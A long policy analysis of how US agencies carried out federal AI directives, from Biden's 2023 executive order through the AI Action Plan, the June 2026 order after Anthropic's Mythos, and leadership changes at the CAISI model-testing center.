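OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI soon became a public concern. Over the next year, the White House collected voluntary safety promises from leading developers and drafted a directive much longer than any before it. Biden signed it eleven months after ChatGPT came out, compared with eight weeks between Mythos and the June 2026 order.

Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 requirements in Executive Order 14110, on subjects including cybersecurity, civil rights, immigration and hiring. Deadlines ran from 30 to 540 days. Most of the order directed federal agencies, but it also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful systems report the results of their safety tests.

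The White House said agencies had completed every task due by January 28, 2024, 90 days after the AI executive order was issued. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), checked that claim against evidence other than the White House's own fact sheet. HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* repeated the check at 180 days.

| Days after signing | Tasks due so far | White House count of tasks done | Stanford: fully done | Stanford: in progress | Stanford: no conclusive evidence |
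|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 21 | 21 | 11 (52 percent) | 8 | 2 |
| 180 | 69 | 69 | 49 (71 percent) | 11 | 9 |

The two counts conflict less than they seem to, because Stanford HAI marked a task as in progress if agencies had to keep working on it after the deadline. For example, the State Department had started a pilot program for renewing visas inside the United States, but the order also called for enough visa appointments for AI experts from then on, so officials and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the task was complete. For the unverified tasks, the question was whether the work had been done at all. The fact sheet reported that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, but the Stanford team could find no other evidence of it.

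Much of the early work was also easy to finish. In the first 90 days, agencies created two task forces and published seven requests for information or comments. These steps were necessary, but the harder tasks, such as turning the public's answers into rules, came later. At 180 days, Stanford HAI could confirm completion of 54 of the 150 requirements, including some that weren't yet due.

Government auditors, who can ask agencies for unpublished documents, reached a more positive result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 of the order's requirements on management and hiring and found all of them fully implemented. The sample was favorable, though, because GAO had picked tasks with clear deliverables, all assigned to the White House or a central management agency. Some required little, such as to "consider" giving AI projects priority for funding. The General Services Administration,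 which manages buildings and purchasing for other agencies, also finished one task late, finalizing its framework for approving new cloud technologies in June 2024, five months after it was due.

At the end of October 2024, the White House said agencies had completed more than one hundred actions under Biden's AI executive order, each on schedule. Trump revoked the order less than three months later, 448 days after it was signed and before its longest deadlines, set at 540 days, had arrived. The Commerce Department didn't publish its proposed rule requiring developers to report their safety tests every quarter until September 2024, and it never made the rule final.

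Some of the work done under Biden's AI order outlasted it. OMB's replacement memorandum of April 2025 kept the chief AI officers, so agencies did not have to undo those appointments. By GAO's count, agencies still had 94 AI requirements with government-wide effects in July 2025. In 2024, GAO had closed its recommendation that OMB publish a schedule for its AI guidance, because Biden's order contained one. A year later, GAO still counted the recommendation as carried out, although the order had been revoked.

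### What changed between 12 and 86 percent

Wang and colleagues found that agencies' compliance with requirements to write plans rose from 12 percent under the 2019 order to 86 percent under Biden's order, but the two figures cover different groups of agencies. For the 2019 order, five of 41 agencies complied, and the 41 included small regulators such as the Federal Maritime Commission. For Biden's order, the group was the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees, and 30 of these 35 complied. Larger agencies have more staff to write plans. Among parent agencies of all sizes, 55 of 86 (64 percent) had responded by October 2024.

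The later task was easier in some ways. Agencies only had to describe how they would manage their own use of AI, while the 2019 order asked them to review their legal powers over private industry. Agencies could also comply by declaring that they did not use AI and had no plans to, as 13 of them did.

The improvement remains when only large agencies are compared. Of the 41 agencies in the earlier study, 19 fall under the Chief Financial Officers Act, and about a quarter of those (five) had published a plan. In 2024, all 24 agencies under the act published one. The later count also came less than a month after the deadline, compared with 18 months for the earlier one. Large agencies therefore became much better at publishing the required plans, even if the jump from 12 to 86 percent overstates the change across government.

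It is less clear whether agencies became better at managing AI. Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater", in which officials concentrate on meeting formal requirements because the deadlines leave little time for anything else. Twenty-eight of the 42 full plans identified barriers to using AI responsibly, most often a lack of money, skilled staff or computing infrastructure. Listing these barriers in a published plan is more useful than writing "None", but it does not remove them.

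### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, OSTP published a nonbinding white paper, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles were that AI systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data, and that people should know when a system affects them and be able to reach a human instead. A year later, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold searched the public records of 15 departments to see whether the Blueprint had changed anything (*Who Followed the Blueprint?*, 2024).

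Five departments mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had acted in line with at least one of its principles, but Lage and colleagues found it difficult to trace any of these steps to the Blueprint. Several departments had begun similar work earlier. The health department had published a guide to trustworthy AI in 2021, and NIST had started its framework for managing AI risks the same year. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 as part of a plan to comply with Trump's 2020 order. Worry about ChatGPT probably also influenced departments more than the Blueprint did.

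The study can't rule out that the Blueprint influenced officials who didn't cite it. They had no duty to cite it, whereas an agency answering an executive order usually has to name the order, so public records will tend to show more influence for orders than for advice. Lage and colleagues suggested that interviews and a search of officials' speeches might find more evidence of influence.

The Blueprint is an imperfect guide to the AI Action Plan. Both are advisory, but the Plan gives many of its tasks to named agencies, while the Blueprint only set out principles for anyone who builds or uses AI.

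### Deadlines, owners, attention and staff

Dean Ball observed that agencies implement the provisions with deadlines, but the figures for the earlier directives only partly support this. In Trump's two orders, Lawrence and colleagues verified that agencies carried out 7 of the 22 requirements with a deadline (32 percent) and 4 of the 17 without one (24 percent). Adding the statute, whose four requirements with deadlines all went undone, makes the shares almost equal, at 27 and 26 percent. Deadlines do make failure easier to see. All seven requirements that the study marked as not done had deadlines, while most requirements without one were marked unknown.

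Naming the responsible agency helps because an agency is unlikely to do work it doesn't know is its own. The confusion over "implementing agencies" in 2019 let dozens of regulators assume the order applied to someone else. But clear responsibility was not enough. The AI in Government Act made OPM solely responsible for creating the new job category and set a deadline, and OPM still had not created it in May 2024.

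White House attention seems to have made more difference, and the best evidence is OMB's guidance on using AI. The statute required the guidance by October 2021, but OMB still had not issued it two years later. Biden's order asked for similar guidance within 150 days, and OMB issued it on the last day. GAO judged that the new memorandum also met most of the old statutory requirement. OMB had a deadline both times, but the White House published regular progress reports only the second time. ChatGPT had also made the guidance more urgent by then, so White House attention may not fully explain the difference.

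The same contrast exists within OPM. GAO found that by June 2024 OPM had completed all four hiring tasks that Biden's order assigned to it alone, but had not finished the job category from the 2020 statute. Creating a job category is probably more work than writing a memorandum on pay. Still, OPM had enough capacity to finish four tasks in a few months, and the White House's priorities may have taken staff time from the older duty.

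Outside pressure can work in a similar way. After the Stanford team released its first results in December 2022, at least eight agencies published a list of AI uses or an explanation. Congress held hearings and asked for regular updates. Pressure from auditors alone has had less effect. GAO made 35 recommendations on unmet AI requirements in 2023 and reported that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

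Attention cannot replace people with the right skills, however. In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) studied more than 22,000 regulations reviewed by the OMB office that oversees agencies' rules. They found that reviews also depended on the office's workload, staffing and vacant leadership posts, which could hold back even rules the president wanted, although political scientists often treat the office as the president's instrument. A president who fills an agency's agenda without adding staff may therefore slow the work. The shortage of skilled staff is severe in AI. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent into government.

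Capacity also differs between agencies more than people often assume, according to new measures by Bednar (2025). This makes uniform deadlines awkward, because sixty days may be ample for a department with a technology office of several hundred people but too short for a commission with a handful. Some of the chief AI officers interviewed in 2024 thought a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time officer.

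Agencies can also influence a directive before the president signs it. Rudalevige (2021), in *By Executive Order*, examined more than 500 executive orders since the 1930s and over 200 that presidents never issued. Agencies had proposed the vast majority of the orders, and officials across the executive branch negotiated over the text. The Cato Institute highlights the book's chapter on "central clearance", in which OMB circulates a draft and other agencies push for changes. Resistance at this stage can delay or stop an order. The president often signs only after a long negotiation, even though needing a single signature makes executive orders look quick compared with budgets.

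Rosenblum explains in *Pluralizing the Executive* that Rudalevige sees a president as choosing between "making" an order, by having White House staff write it, and "buying" one from an agency, which brings the agency's expertise. An order that an agency proposed probably gives it work that its staff already want to do and know how to do. When White House staff write an order in a hurry after an alarm, they have less time to find out what agencies can manage. These are inferences, because Rudalevige studied how orders come about, not how well agencies carry them out. Biden's order is a partial counterexample, since the White House drove it and agencies still finished most of the early tasks.

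It is impossible to say how much each factor contributed to the improvement after 2023, because Biden's order introduced clearer tasks, named owners, more deadlines and closer White House supervision at the same time, and followed a surge of public interest in AI. OMB's guidance and OPM's unfinished job category suggest that supervision mattered more than legal force. If so, implementation depends on the same bursts of attention that produce the directives. Agencies work faster while the White House is watching, and the slowest tasks, such as hiring and regulation, are the most likely to be unfinished when its attention shifts.

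### What public records can't show

The study of the 2019 and 2020 directives could not establish whether agencies had met 26 of the 45 requirements. The true completion rate was therefore between 27 percent, if they had met none of the 26, and 84 percent, if they had met all of them. Some agencies had good reasons not to publish their work. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish detailed assessments of AI risks to power, water and other critical systems under Biden's order, because even a list of agencies that were behind could have helped an attacker.

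The low end of that range is more plausible for the early directives because many of their requirements were to publish something, so a missing document was itself a failure to comply. GAO, which could see internal documents, also found that in 2023 only 10 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had met all the AI requirements specific to them. Another 12 had met some, and one was exempt. For 2024, however, GAO's later finding on Biden's order suggests that the public record may understate what agencies did.

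The June 2026 order would be harder for outsiders to check than any of these, because its tests and framework are secret. Researchers using Stanford's method could record that officials say the framework exists, but could not tell whether it meets the order's terms or how often agencies use it.

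## What happened to the AI Action Plan after the alarm

Agencies had been carrying out the AI Action Plan for eight and a half months when Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026, and they continued afterwards. By late August they had made visible progress on about two-thirds of its recommendations but had finished few of them. The plan had chosen agencies to lead model testing and the sharing of warnings about software flaws, the work most relevant to the alarm, but the June order put different agencies in charge.

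### How much of the plan agencies had carried out

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) provides the fullest public count, sorting 103 recommendations by their status on August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7 percent |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52 percent |
| In progress | 9 | 9 percent |
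| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32 percent |

The reviewers gave credit only for work they could verify in public, so the last group mixes tasks nobody has started with tasks agencies may have finished in secret. If agencies had finished all 33 of those, the completed share would be 39 percent instead of 7. The standard for completion was lenient, though, because a recommendation could count once an agency had issued the right document or opened the right program, whether or not anything had changed as a result. Most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, funding announcements and similar paperwork.

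The total matches the plan's text, which has 103 bullets under its "Recommended Policy Actions" headings in AGORA's copy. One of them, on building national security tests for AI, is repeated word for word. More than half of the bullets are in the first pillar.

| Pillar | Bullets in the plan | Furthest along by August 27 | Not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 58 | Ways for agencies to buy AI, model evaluations, computing for researchers | A financial market for computing power; evidence of better purchasing across government |
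| Infrastructure | 29 | Federal sites for data centers, a coordinated permit process | Completed data centers, added power, shorter waits for permits |
| Diplomacy and security | 16 | An export program with 78 applications, evaluations of foreign models | Chosen export packages, new enforcement of biosecurity screening |

The Wilson Center found that departments had the strongest record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing something themselves. Their record was weaker on recommendations that required construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. Agencies followed a similar pattern in the first 90 days of Biden's order, setting up task forces and issuing requests for comment before completing the harder work.

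Only parts of this count can be checked against other sources. A tracker by CSET (2025) lists the lead agency, supporting agencies and type of action for each provision, but not whether the work was completed. Its data stop in November 2025.

Agencies' own announcements confirm that many of the programs exist. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* lists USAi, a platform where civilian agencies can try out AI models, and GenAI.mil, a Pentagon counterpart with more than 1.5 million active users by June 2026. But it also credits the plan with projects the plan never mentions, such as the Genesis Mission on AI for science and a health department network for exchanging medical records. Ball had noticed agencies citing the plan in support of such projects. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible data center sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out. Counts of this kind therefore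 include work that fits the plan but that the plan didn't cause.

### Work the alarm touched and work it did not

Mythos had no obvious bearing on most of the plan, including its work on permits. One of the executive orders Trump signed with the plan told agencies to put data centers through FAST-41, a process that coordinates federal permits for large projects. An expansion in Richmond by the data center company QTS was the first to enter the process, and a campus in Ohio followed. The Energy Department chose a first round of four federal sites, and officials picked a company to negotiate a lease at one of them, on the Savannah River in South Carolina. None of this had yet produced a finished data center under the plan.

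The Labor Department published a framework for teaching people about AI, opened an apprenticeship portal and announced about $50 million in retraining grants. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely. The foundation's shared computing program had supported more than 600 research teams. The plan also called for a market where universities and startups could buy computing power as traders buy commodities, but the government had not created one.

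Of the tasks more closely related to the alarm, model testing had advanced further than most. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. All three models are Chinese, so this work falls under the plan's recommendation to study adversaries' AI. It is little evidence of progress on the separate recommendation to test American frontier models with their developers. CAISI did some of that testing too, including on Fable 5's safeguards, but the public record does not show how other agencies used its findings.

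Information sharing changed the most. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where operators of hospitals, banks and power grids could exchange warnings about AI-related threats. More than six months later, officials were still discussing its design. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that they did not want to duplicate what companies already had. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told an industry audience that the government wanted to "get that relationship right". By the end of July, less than two months after the June order, the White House had announced a different body, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, and said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports.

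The plan warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks in the same sentence, which makes biosecurity a useful comparison. It recommended that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. It also told OSTP to bring suppliers together to share information about suspicious customers. By August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no new government-wide enforcement mechanism or sharing arrangement, though it acknowledges that some work may be secret. Only cyberattacks had an alarm like Mythos, which fits the idea that an alarm does more than a written warning to get a task moving. But this is only one comparison, and changing the conditions on research grants across the government may simply take longer than opening a clearinghouse.

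### Deadlines that agencies missed before Mythos

Some of the president's AI priorities were already late when the alarm came. The December 2025 order against state AI laws gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to complete three tasks. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on April 24 that none of the three had been completed or publicly announced:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI models, including when it overrides state laws that would alter a model's truthful answers.
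- The Commerce Department was to publish a review of state AI laws and refer the "onerous" ones to a Justice Department task force.
- Commerce was also to set conditions that could cost states with certain AI laws some of their federal broadband money.

An FTC spokesman promised a policy statement "very soon", and a White House official said more progress would follow in the coming weeks and months. The delay also held up a fourth task, the Federal Communications Commission's consideration of a national reporting standard for AI, because the commission's 90 days would start only after Commerce had identified the state laws in question.

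The alarm is a poor explanation for the missed deadline, which passed 27 days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic's leaders had described the system to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon", according to people the Wilson Center cites, but a private briefing on hacking is unlikely to have kept the FTC from finishing a statement on consumer law. The difficulty of the work is a more likely cause, since agencies had three months to develop new legal positions that could survive a court challenge. Other parts of the same effort went faster. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, and in March the White House published the four-page proposal for Congress that the order required.

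Unlike most of the Action Plan's recommendations, these tasks had a named agency, a fixed date and a president who cared about the subject. If agencies could still miss the date by more than six weeks, a recommendation that was late in August may have been late for ordinary reasons.

### Whether the alarm delayed, sped up or replaced the plan

The clearest sign of a speed-up is in information sharing about software flaws, where a 30-day deadline led to a working body after months of talks about a similar one. The change in who does this work is better described as a replacement than a speed-up. There is no comparable evidence that the alarm delayed permits, workforce grants or research programs, but the available data could easily miss such a delay.

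The Wilson Center's figures describe a single day, 400 days after the plan came out. Mythos was public for only the last 142 of those days. To tell whether agencies sped up or slowed down after that, we would need a count for early April made by the same method. CSET's tracker cannot provide one because it does not record completion.

Even two matching counts would leave the cause uncertain. Programs often take most of a year to reach their first grants or site selections, so the pace might have risen in mid-2026 without any alarm. A researcher could compare the change in pace for cyber tasks with the change for permits and workforce programs, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed pace together. But the work differs, since cyber agencies can do much of theirs in secret and data centers need land and power. Both groups also need attention from the same White House officials,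 so the alarm may have slowed the permits by drawing those officials away, making the cyber tasks look faster by comparison.

The counterfactual is hard to define because OpenAI had a model with comparable hacking abilities within weeks of Mythos. Without Mythos, the alarm would probably have come slightly later.

### Who tests models and who shares warnings

The change in responsibility is easier to establish because both texts specify who is assigned the work. The table compares the plan with the June order as published in the Federal Register.

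| Work | Action Plan, July 2025 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for national security risks | CAISI leads, with other agencies that have the expertise | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the tests; the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| Risks to test for | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; new security flaws | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
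| Commerce's role | Leads, through CAISI | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Sharing threat information | DHS leads the AI-ISAC, with CAISI and the national cyber director's office | No mention of the AI-ISAC |
| Handling software flaws | Agencies pass known AI flaws to companies through existing channels | The Treasury forms a new clearinghouse, after consulting the cyber director, the NSA and CISA |
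| Deadlines | None | 30 days for the clearinghouse, 60 for the tests |

The order moved the lead on testing from CAISI, a civilian center that publishes some of its results, to agencies that work with classified tests. It also narrowed the focus to cyber capabilities. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but could help someone make a nerve agent would fall under the plan's testing program but outside the order's definition of a covered frontier model. The order did not cancel the plan's recommendation, so CAISI could keep testing for other dangers, and officials could still bring it into the cyber tests under a clause on coordination with other agencies.

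CAISI's omission from the order was at least partly deliberate. The center had recently announced new agreements to test models but was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked out the order, according to a source in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Commerce declined to explain the omission. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

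The two documents address overlapping but different problems with software flaws. The plan said that AI would become more useful to both attackers and defenders, but its recommendations for critical infrastructure mostly concern "AI-specific vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses in AI systems, such as training data poisoned by an attacker. Mythos found flaws in operating systems and other ordinary software. The AI-ISAC might have been able to cover those, since it was meant to deal with AI-related security threats in general, but nobody had designed it to sort and repair thousands of newly discovered bugs.

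The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, does have that job. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA, the Pentagon, infrastructure operators and open-source software maintainers. Officials planned to use Mythos and other closed models to search for flaws. They had also worked with a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University on a new platform for outside reports.

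The plan had favored existing channels, and there was still a case for them. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, told CyberScoop that some of them could probably be copied for AI threats, since phishing may be "still phishing" when an AI tool does it. He added that AI might also be different enough to need something new. The White House official who briefed reporters took the second view, describing a sudden jump in the number of flaws people were finding.

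Gold Eagle's legal footing was not fully settled. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis from late July, notes that the main legal protections for companies that share cyber information were authorized only until September 30, 2026. Those protections are set by statute, so an executive order cannot extend them. The firm also saw an early emphasis on financial institutions in the Treasury's statements. Banks may well be the right place to start, but the plan had called for an exchange across all critical sectors, and a water utility has less reason than a bank to work with the Treasury.

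### The framework that the White House kept private

The order's 60-day deadline for a voluntary framework fell on Saturday, August 1. On Monday a White House official said the administration had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff went through the final version with invited companies on Tuesday, and uninvited firms did not learn what was in it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

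The White House chose to keep the framework secret, though the order did not require it. The order classifies the tests, and the threshold for covered models is also secret, which makes sense if publishing either would help an attacker or let a developer train a model to stay just below the threshold. The framework itself is unclassified, but the official told Axios that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

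People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments. Only certain employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models rather than early versions. This makes the tests more relevant, but the government may first see a model after the developer has planned its launch.

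The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and modify, and states that it does not restrict them after release. This fits the Action Plan, which promised open models a "supportive environment", but is harder to reconcile with the alarm. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so testing it beforehand would be more valuable than testing a closed one. A voluntary American framework would have had little influence over Chinese developers, whose open models CAISI was already testing, but it could have invited American developers to submit theirs.

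The leaked account also makes it less clear who is in charge. According to Axios' sources, various administration officials conduct the review, rather than a single office. This is consistent with the order, which lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered but does not name anyone to run the review that follows. Still, a company with a complaint might struggle to find the responsible official.

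The framework had still not been released on October 13, a month after CBS News reported that it had not been published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December, four months after finishing it.

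The agencies met their deadline by the June order's own terms, a better result than the FTC and Commerce achieved in March. But the comparison somewhat favors the June order, because Commerce's review of state laws had to be published and might end up in court, while the framework only had to satisfy the White House and the companies that chose to join. Officials can finish a document faster if no outsider will check it, but then outsiders can't tell whether they finished it.

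### The memorandum on adopting AI faster

Three days after signing an order meant to help the government inspect powerful models, the administration announced a memorandum telling national security agencies to use them sooner. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that it calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting their models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Axios lists several of its deadlines:

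| Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons | Three months |
| Revise purchasing so that agencies can quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers | 120 days |
| Start a program in which AI companies and agencies share threat intelligence and test systems together | By October |
| Develop standard methods for testing national security AI | By October |

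Most of this had a counterpart in the Action Plan, which already called for faster adoption in the military, work with developers to protect their technology, and an intelligence community standard for reliable AI. The update on weapons and the emphasis on several suppliers were new. The emphasis on several suppliers may reflect the Pentagon's experience in the spring, when it was trying to cut off Anthropic while the NSA used the company's newest model.

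The memorandum is evidence that the administration kept promoting AI after Mythos. A model that can break into an adversary's networks is both frightening and useful, and officials responded to both qualities with directives in the same week. The two directives can support each other. An agency that tests a model for 30 days before release learns how to use it, and one that uses AI daily has staff who can judge a developer's warnings. But carrying out both requires the same scarce specialists, especially at the NSA, and the officials responsible for inspecting a model have a reason to want it in service quickly.

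Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that a gap might open between the administration's policy and its implementation. He cited departures of skilled staff and the administration's readiness to change course whenever the president's views shift. The memorandum gave agencies a second set of deadlines while they were still working to meet those in the order, which could widen such a gap even if the president never changed his mind.

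### Departure from the plan or extension of it

Whitford and Dress (2026) write in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that leaps in hacking and autonomy made the plan's emphasis on national security look prescient. They say the White House then departed from the plan in its response to the danger, which left markets uncertain.

The June order departed less from the AI Action Plan than it seems to people who remember only the plan's attack on red tape. The case for continuity rests on the plan's text. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* lists the plan's cyber measures, which show that security was part of it from the start. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", a term the administration dislikes, but addresses some of the same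 concerns as matters of national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the June order in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity.

However, the AI Action Plan is so vague that a later response's consistency with it proves little about whether officials had that response in mind. Soon after the plan's publication, Montgomery and Siskind (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called it vague and contradictory, with many parts incomplete or unrealistic. For example, its recommendation to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" developers could cover anything from a friendly exchange of test results to a month of exclusive government access.

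Critics who see a departure from the plan point mainly to officials' actions in June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up an involuntary licensing system in practice, and cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The foundation generally favors lighter regulation and the center is progressive, so shared politics do not explain their agreement. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

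Their argument is stronger about the effect than about the cause. Commerce restricted Fable 5 using export-law powers it already had, so it could have done so without Trump's order. But after Kessler's warning to companies that ignore the voluntary process, a developer may treat an invitation as mandatory.

The best evidence that the administration departed from the plan is the plan's passage on open models, which calls the decision whether and how to release any model, open or closed, "fundamentally up to the developer". The June order is still consistent with that principle, at least on paper, because a company can refuse the review and release its model anyway. The export controls contradicted the principle, and the request to OpenAI strained it. The export controls also show how little the plan guided the administration's choice of tools. The plan had recommended new controls on components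 of chipmaking equipment, to keep them from China. By late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the administration had made no major revisions to the Biden-era controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Commerce, however, had taken three days to restrict an American company's models.

The administration later moved partway back toward the plan's approach. After six companies signed the September accord, Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick with self-regulation. The June order could belong with either that approach or the export controls, depending on what happens to a developer who declines a review. The White House's unpublished framework may specify this.

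## How changes of control affect the center that tests models

In July 2025 the AI Action Plan made CAISI, a small office inside NIST, the government's lead tester of frontier models. By November 2026 the center had formally lost that role, gone through two directors, taken a new name and begun reporting informally to the White House. It kept testing models throughout. The changes came mostly from disagreements among senior officials over who should control the tests, and they made the center harder to run, work in and deal with.

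### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his AI order. No statute created it, so a later commerce secretary could rename or redirect it without asking Congress. The institute also could not force companies to hand over models. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their work, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024.

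Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June. Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* described a move away from overall safety toward a center that would "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. The companies' relationships with the institute carried over to CAISI, so the center seems to have lost little besides its old mission statement in this first change of control.

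### Two directors between April and July

The center's leadership became much less stable in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. Commerce picked Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns started on a Monday, and the White House forced Burns out that Thursday, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials objected to Burns's time at Anthropic, which the administration was fighting in court. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, reports that the White House had only just realized that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

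The Commerce Department's version is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose someone else, Chris Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had actually started the job. The Post's version explains the timing better, because a department that just preferred another candidate would normally realize that before Burns's first week.

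White House policy toward Anthropic was inconsistent that week. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent had met Dario Amodei to repair relations six days before Burns left. An official who judges a former employer's models has a conflict of interest, which government ethics rules usually address by having the official step aside from decisions about that company. Burns might have had to step aside from decisions about two of the largest developers, which is a lot for the head of a testing center. But most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at one of the few companies that build them. If the White House rules out people from those companies, it will have few experienced candidates left.

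Fall directed the center for about three months. Axios reported on July 20 that a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. If so, Commerce had chosen a temporary director in the same month that Mythos made the job urgent. Morris notes in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the department gave no public reason for the resignation. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as the center's acting director while running the rest of the institute. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on November 8, almost 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that the center still did not have one.

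### The missing announcement and the halt in publishing

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release. The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days. The center's staff were told to remove it but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The agreements apparently remained in effect, since officials had reviewed one of Google's top models by October.

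A broader restriction followed in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. CAISI could still evaluate models and share its findings inside the government.

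Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and show the dangers of Chinese models. CAISI's published work on DeepSeek, for example, had described security weaknesses that an American business would want to know about before building on DeepSeek's models. Budd asked the White House to let the center keep publishing "to the extent possible". In August, members of Congress again asked about the missing reports.

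The halt was only partial. NIST still published its notice about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in August, and the center's draft guidance was open for comment in December. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, so the restriction may apply mainly to evaluations, perhaps with exceptions for Chinese models. The White House has not published the restriction's terms.

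Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a particular system could help an attacker do the same. But CAISI could leave out such details and still publish an overall result, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for Mythos. Without a published result, a hospital or bank has to rely on what the developer says about its own model.

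### Who should test the models

The Next Web reported on June 2 that people involved in the argument over testing called it a "knife fight". The Commerce Department wanted to keep testing under civilian control. National security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to examine frontier models before release. A third, pro-industry group thought almost any formal review would slow American companies down.

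Commerce officials argued that companies cooperate with a civilian center because they trust it. If the tests moved to the intelligence agencies, they said, companies would stop volunteering and other countries would regard safety testing as a weapon. American developers sell their models abroad, and a European customer might reasonably worry about software that US intelligence agencies had studied for a month. In May, however, at least some of the companies wanted intelligence agencies to lead the review, but early in June OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI.

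The national security officials had a strong argument based on the NSA's expertise. A model that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system is useful to a spy or a soldier. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work in a way that NIST cannot, and it can test models on classified networks. The cyber director's office proposed a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential, but wanted it to work alongside CAISI instead of replacing it.

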